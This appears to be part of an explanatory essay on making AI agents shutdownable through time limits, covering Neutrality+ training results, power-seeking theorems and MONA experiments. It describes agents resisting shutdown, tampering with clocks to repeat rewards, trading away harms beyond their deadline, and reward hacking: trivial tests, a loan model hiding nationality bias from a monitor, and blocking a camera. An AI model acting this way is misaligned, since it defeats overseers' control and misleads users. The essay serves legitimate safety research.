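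No utility function over histories can represent such an agent. Let X be a short history, Y a long one, and Y+ the same as Y but with an extra coin. The agent has no preference between X and Y, or between X and Y+, so all three would need the same utility. But it prefers Y+ to Y, so Y+ would need a higher utility than Y. Thornley calls these preferences *incomplete*. Results like those of Soares and colleagues assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent.

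In the real world, the agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley argues that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to *Neutrality+*. Under Neutrality+, when two options allow the same possible lengths, the agent finds the expected utility of each option given each length, adds these up without weighting them by how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the larger sum.

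Suppose a run is equally likely to last two steps or five. If the agent leaves its off switch alone, it collects 3 coins in a short run and 6 in a long one. Guarding the switch costs 1 coin in either case but lowers the chance of a short run to 10 per cent. An agent that maximises expected coins guards the switch, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 is more than the 4.5 it would otherwise average. An agent with Neutrality+ compares the unweighted sums, 3 + 6 = 9 and 2 + 5 = 7, and leaves the switch alone.

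To train agents in this way, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. An agent plays many episodes that look identical to it and can't remember which lengths it chose before. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier episodes with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. They set λ to 0.9. If there are two lengths and both earlier episodes were short, the multiplier in the third is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it can't take turns, so the best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

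An experiment published in December 2025 tested this in a small grid where an episode lasted four steps by default and a button added four more. The agent could collect a coin worth 2 in a short episode or one worth 3 in a long one. Ten agents were trained with this reward and ten with ordinary rewards.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | Reward that discourages repeated lengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.9945 |
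| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

Neutrality measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between episode lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose, so it doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short episode. For example, an agent that collects the coin worth 2 half the time and the coin worth 3 otherwise averages 2.5, while one that always presses the button averages 3.

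That experiment used one main grid and agents that stored their choices in a table. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With two learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards, possibly because random choices reduced overfitting. A language model that chose from written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

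A harder test is whether such agents will give something up to change when they shut down. Cullen and colleagues later gave two language models that option in situations unlike their training. Training cut Qwen's average probability of taking it from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. An agent with Neutrality+ would never give anything up merely to change the probabilities of shutting down at different times, so training produced only part of the behaviour the theory describes.

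In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neutrality about length reduces performance too much. In one example, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five and lets the agent collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. If it could collect 1 coin in a short run and 1,000 in a long one, it would average about 500.

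Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins collected. Thornley argues in defence that real choices usually leave several run lengths possible, and that an agent with Neutrality+ can then still pursue its goals effectively. This weakens the example, but the agent would still refuse to give anything up for a longer run when more time would be valuable.

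An agent with a shutdown timer set for step 5 would press the button in Thorstad's example, collect the extra coins, and still have a reason to be off by step 5. It would also delay a shutdown due at step 2, which neutrality about length is meant to prevent.

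## Checking what the time limit leaves uncontrolled

Backward induction starts by giving every state at step τ the value 0, so a tidy flat and a burning one have the same value at that point. A time-bounded agent is therefore indifferent to what happens after the horizon and has no reason to prevent later harm.

Suppose the robot in the soup task can turn off the burner as it takes the pan off the heat at step 3, and a burner left on will start a fire at step 6. Taking the pan off earns 5 whether or not the robot turns off the burner, so a robot that maximises its score may leave it on. If turning it off delayed the robot slightly and cut the reward to 4.9, the robot would score higher by leaving it on.

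To look for such problems, a designer can list the states that the robot might leave behind at step τ and ask whether anyone would mind the differences between them. A terminal reward can then cover each difference, for instance by adding 1 if the burner is off. This works only for differences that someone can foresee and measure. A reader of Dalrymple's post described a skyscraper that collapses as soon as it is finished, because of a fault that people can't detect. A terminal reward for a sound building would require an accurate forecast of how long it will stand, the kind of long-range judgement that the time limit seemed to make unnecessary.

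### Resources and security before the deadline

Agents with very different goals may find the same things useful, such as having money or staying switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about when this happens. It defines the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, over a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

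To decide what is best for "most" reward functions, they take any reward function, swap which states get which rewards, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each option. If one action makes available a copy of everything that another action does, plus more, it tends to be optimal at every discount factor. Few environments have exactly this symmetry. The more general theorem, which covers shutdown, applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Such agents tend not to end up in any one given state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state that no action leaves.

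Dalrymple's post cites these theorems as showing that discounted agents with random reward functions tend to avoid shutdown, but the general theorem proves less than that. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect average reward with discount factors just below 1. They also assume a finite number of states, an agent that fully observes the state, and an optimal policy. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

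The shutdown theorem doesn't cover an agent with a fixed horizon. With clock-augmented states, every run finishes in *end*, so the average reward over an endless run is 0 whatever the agent does. But the agent can still tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose it must either switch off or enter a corridor, and one step after entering the corridor it must choose one of three rooms and stay there. Being off, the corridor and each room have random per-step rewards, as above. If k rewarded steps follow the first choice, switching off is best with probability 1/4 + 1/(4k).

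With k = 1, the agent has no time to reach a room, and the probability is 50 per cent. With k = 2 it is 37.5 per cent, and with k = 10 it is 27.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent limit for an endless run. The horizon weakens the preference for staying on only when it leaves little time to use the extra options.

A short horizon limits how much an agent can lose from an early shutdown. In Dalrymple's example, a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and could spend two of them making itself secure. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per minute of folding, and let q be the probability that someone switches it off at the start if it takes no precaution. Its expected reward is 10(1 − q) without the precaution and 8 with it, so the precaution is worthwhile if q is above 20 per cent. In general, a precaution that takes c of the τ minutes is worthwhile if q is above c/τ.

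| Length of the task | Risk above which a two-minute precaution pays | Risk above which a one-day precaution pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 20% | never |
| 1 day | 0.14% | never |
| 30 days | 0.005% | 3.3% |
| 10 years | 0.00004% | 0.03% |

The last column matters because Dalrymple assumes that taking over the world would need at least a day, so a robot with ten minutes has no reason to start. Strong discounting can have a similar effect without a horizon. If the discount factor γ is 0.9999 per minute, a day's delay reduces the total by about 13 per cent, so a one-day precaution is worthwhile only if the risk is higher than that. With γ = 0.999999, the threshold falls to 0.14 per cent.

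These thresholds depend on the timing of the shutdown and of the precaution. If an early shutdown would on average come halfway through the folding, the robot loses only half its reward, and the two-minute precaution is worthwhile only if the risk of shutdown is above 40 per cent. If the robot can secure itself while it folds, the precaution takes no extra time and any risk justifies it. The calculation also leaves out any harm the precaution does to other people, unless the designer includes it in the rewards. "At least a day" is a guess about how fast the agent can work. A designer should compare τ with the time the agent would need to do serious damage, which may be much shorter than the time a person would need.

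### Other agents, successors and imitation

A robot that is indifferent to what happens tomorrow may still trade with agents that care about it. John Wentworth, a researcher who commented on the post, imagined a laundry robot that builds a second machine to gather resources over a long period. The robot promises those resources to another agent in exchange for help with the folding now. Giving them up doesn't lower the robot's utility, because the handover happens after its horizon.

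The same trade can happen in the two rooms. Suppose the robot now gets the 5 for the soup whoever takes the pan off the heat, and a passer-by offers to do it if the robot leaves the back door unlocked overnight. Without the deal, the robot's best total is 7. With the deal, it can watch the front door for all four steps and earn 4 + 5 = 9, and a burglary at step 20 would not affect its score. It would therefore accept, even if unlocking the back door took a step it could have spent in the Hall.

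Dalrymple agreed, added the objection to the post, and replied that an endless horizon gives an agent with almost any goal reasons to seek long-term power. A finite horizon avoids adding those reasons but does nothing about reasons that come from the environment. Another reader noted that such reasons can arise even if the environment contains no long-term planner. Suppose agent A cares about steps 0 to 3, agent B about steps 2 to 5, and agent C about steps 4 to 7. A can trade control of a server to B, which wants it only because C will trade something for it at step 5. Every deal takes place within both parties' horizons, yet A has a reason to acquire something that will still be valuable at step 5.

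A designer can test for this by offering the agent deals whose downsides all come after τ. An optimal agent will accept any such deal that raises its score, so the designer has to anticipate harmful acts, such as unlocking the back door, and penalize them when they happen.

A related problem is that the robot may create successors that outlast the time limit. A robot that has ten minutes may do best by writing a program to run a second folding machine. The robot earns the same score whether the program stops after ten minutes or never stops, so if the stopping rule takes time to write, the robot will leave it out. This is a weaker problem than the trade because the robot has no motive to make the program permanent. The designer can require that nothing the robot started is still running at the last step, but then an inspector has to find every such program, and the robot might hide one if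 it could do so easily.

The rewards can also favour long-term plans directly. Suppose the robot earns 1 at each step for doing what an experienced housekeeper would do. The housekeeper stocks the cupboard for next month and keeps a spare key, so the robot does too, although it has only four steps. Dalrymple lists imitation of people as an exception for this reason. The horizon limits only which steps are rewarded, so R(t) can still reward an action at step 2 because of what it achieves at step 200.

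### An unreliable clock

The argument for time consistency assumed that the robot knows the clock reading. Suppose it is in the Hall and can't tell whether this is step 1 or step 2, but will learn which it was immediately after acting. Let p be the probability that it is step 2. From the values computed earlier, staying is worth 6 at step 1 and 2 at step 2, while moving is worth 5 at either. Staying is therefore worth

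6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p

on average, and the robot should move once p is above 1/4. With a working clock, it would stay at step 1 and move at step 2, for an average of 6 − p. The uncertainty costs it the most at p = 1/4, where it loses 0.75.

If it doesn't learn the time afterwards either, it should be quicker to move. If it stays first, its best plan is then to cross at the next step, which is worth 6 if it began at step 1 and 1 if it began at step 2. This plan is worth 6 − 5p on average, so the threshold drops to 1/5.

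Uncertainty about whether the horizon has passed is more serious. Suppose the robot's clock reads 4, but the robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the clock is fast and it is still step 3. Staying in the Kitchen for the soup is worth 0.05, and switching off is worth 0. If the time is up, nothing the robot does can lower its score, so it acts as if there were time left. A more accurate clock doesn't help, because any chance above zero leads to the same choice. One reader described an extreme case, in which an agent spends the time after its deadline trying to invent a time machine.

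The shutdown timer changes this calculation. If carrying on gains 5 when there is enough time left and loses 400 when there isn't, the robot should carry on only if it is more than 98.8 per cent sure that there is enough time. The robot will then sometimes stop early and lose the soup, but that is usually better than carrying on without enough time.

Dalrymple argues that an optimal agent with a shutdown timer has no incentive to corrupt its clock, because it would then act at the wrong times and incur the penalty. This is right if t is the true number of steps, but a program that gives out the rewards has to read t from some device. If the robot can set that device back to 3 after every step, it can get a reward of 5 for the same soup again and again. A designer should therefore check separately that the agent can read the time accurately and that it can't change the reading that determines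 its reward.

### Goals that outlast the training

Everything so far assumes an agent that maximises the designer's list of rewards. But training only selects a policy that scores well in the training situations. Dalrymple warns in the post that this policy may be a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues an objective of its own, and that this objective may have no time limit.

Suppose every training run of the soup task ends at step 4. One policy tries to maximise the score before step 4, and another tries to keep the Kitchen safe from burning pans for as long as possible. Both take the soup off at step 3, and every training run ends before their behaviour differs. If somebody leaves a robot with the second policy on after step 4, it may keep guarding the stove and resist being removed. Exact backward induction avoids this problem because it computes the policy from the list of reward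 functions, but it is rarely feasible for an agent that acts on camera images or text.

One remedy is to include later clock readings in training. A reader suggested numbering the training periods, showing the model the current number, making the reward negative after a certain point, and letting the model shut itself down. The model would then get direct practice at stopping. It could still learn to stop only in situations that resemble its training. A tester should therefore also leave it running in unfamiliar settings and offer it easy ways to affect what happens later.

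The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained were still sometimes willing to give something up to change when they would shut down, so such training may carry over only partly. But the tests measured neutrality about run length, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model trained on a fixed deadline will learn a goal that extends past it.

### Training with a horizon of one step

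Another way to test a time limit is to shorten the horizon during training and see which behaviour disappears. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did this to prevent *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It drops the later rewards from the usual objective and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, so the agent maximises

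r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. In the soup task without approval, a robot in the Hall at step 2 would stay for its 1 and miss the soup. An overseer who understands the task might add 1 for staying and 5 for moving, the values of being in each room at step 3. The totals are then 2 and 5, so the robot moves. Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that perfect approval of this kind leads to an optimal policy.

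MONA has a sliding horizon of one step. In effect, each step is a separate task, and the designer never joins the tasks with ▷. The agent therefore gains nothing by using an early action to prepare for a later reward.

MONA was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

- *Writing tests and code.* The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It got higher rewards than the MONA agent but did worse on proper tests kept aside for evaluation.
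- *Judging loans.* The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The "right" answers always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that, while the ordinary agent scored more. It described the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor noticed almost nothing.
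- *Pushing boxes.* On a small grid, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both.

In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ordinary agent was using nationality, but weaker evidence that the monitor taught it to hide this. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still put the information into the tone of the summary. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

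In the box experiment, the horizon ranged from one step to the episode's full 50. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the overseer's approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another version, blocking the camera took up to three boxes, and the horizon could safely be longer when more boxes were needed. This fits the laundry example, in which a plan that takes longer than the horizon isn't worth starting. To choose a safe horizon on this basis, a designer would need to know how long the shortest harmful plan is, and they rarely do.

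A short horizon gives no strict guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small problem in which looking one step ahead earns a reward of 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, so more foresight doesn't always increase the reward. An agent with a short horizon can also take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step is rewarded immediately, and then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for the hack deliberately. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test. And if developers have given a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that the training never encouraged.

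The overseer has to base approval of an action on a forecast of its results, because waiting to see the results brings the later rewards back into the objective. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each loan summary, the hack returned, because a slanted summary earned approval by swaying that copy.

Relying on an overseer's forecasts can also make an agent perform worse. The most famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looked like a blunder to experts, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the result with the boxes and then replaced the ideal overseer with learned ones. No hacking appeared in the trial runs with learned approval, but the agents became much worse at the task. The runs used only this one environment and lasted at most 3,072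 training steps, so longer training might recover some of the lost performance.

### How useful a short-sighted agent can be

Dalrymple concludes that time-bounded agents suit only time-bounded tasks, such as folding laundry, and not protecting the world from dangerous AI. An agent with enough time and options to protect the world would also have enough to take control of it, which would probably help the agent score well for the rest of its time. The agent could do a great deal of damage before τ, and people might not be able to undo that damage afterwards.

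A 2026 forum essay gives a more optimistic view of what limited agents can do. It argues that an agent can be useful and avoid being exploited without caring about the whole world and its distant future, because its utility function can depend on its own actions or on a small part of the world. A chess program chooses only among legal moves and never tries to tamper with the clock or insult its opponent, yet it plays far better than any person. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer such agents, since few would want a coding assistant that might risk all their data for a slightly better result.

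The essay also describes a trading agent that copies a profit-maximiser whenever the profit-maximiser's choice is legal, and makes no trade otherwise. A developer could build it by training the profit-maximiser first and then training a second agent to imitate it within the law. This might roughly double the cost of training, and the first agent would have to be safe enough to train. Judging whether an action is legal is also much slower than counting the day's profit.

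These views conflict less than they seem to. The essay is about limits on what an agent cares about, and most of its examples are ordinary jobs that Dalrymple would also give to a limited agent. The trading agent, however, is a poor example of a short-sighted agent. It may earn its reward one trade at a time, but if the profit-maximiser it copies plans years ahead, it will carry out the same plans wherever they are legal. The essay also predicts that the case for limited agents will weaken as AI systems become more capable and people give them broader authority.

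One reader suggested that a designer who divides a long project into short runs can make the runs shorter as the agents become more dangerous. Somebody still has to choose runs that together produce the right result. For example, a person who asks one agent for foundations and another for walls must know what makes a building last, because neither agent will try to keep it standing after its own deadline.
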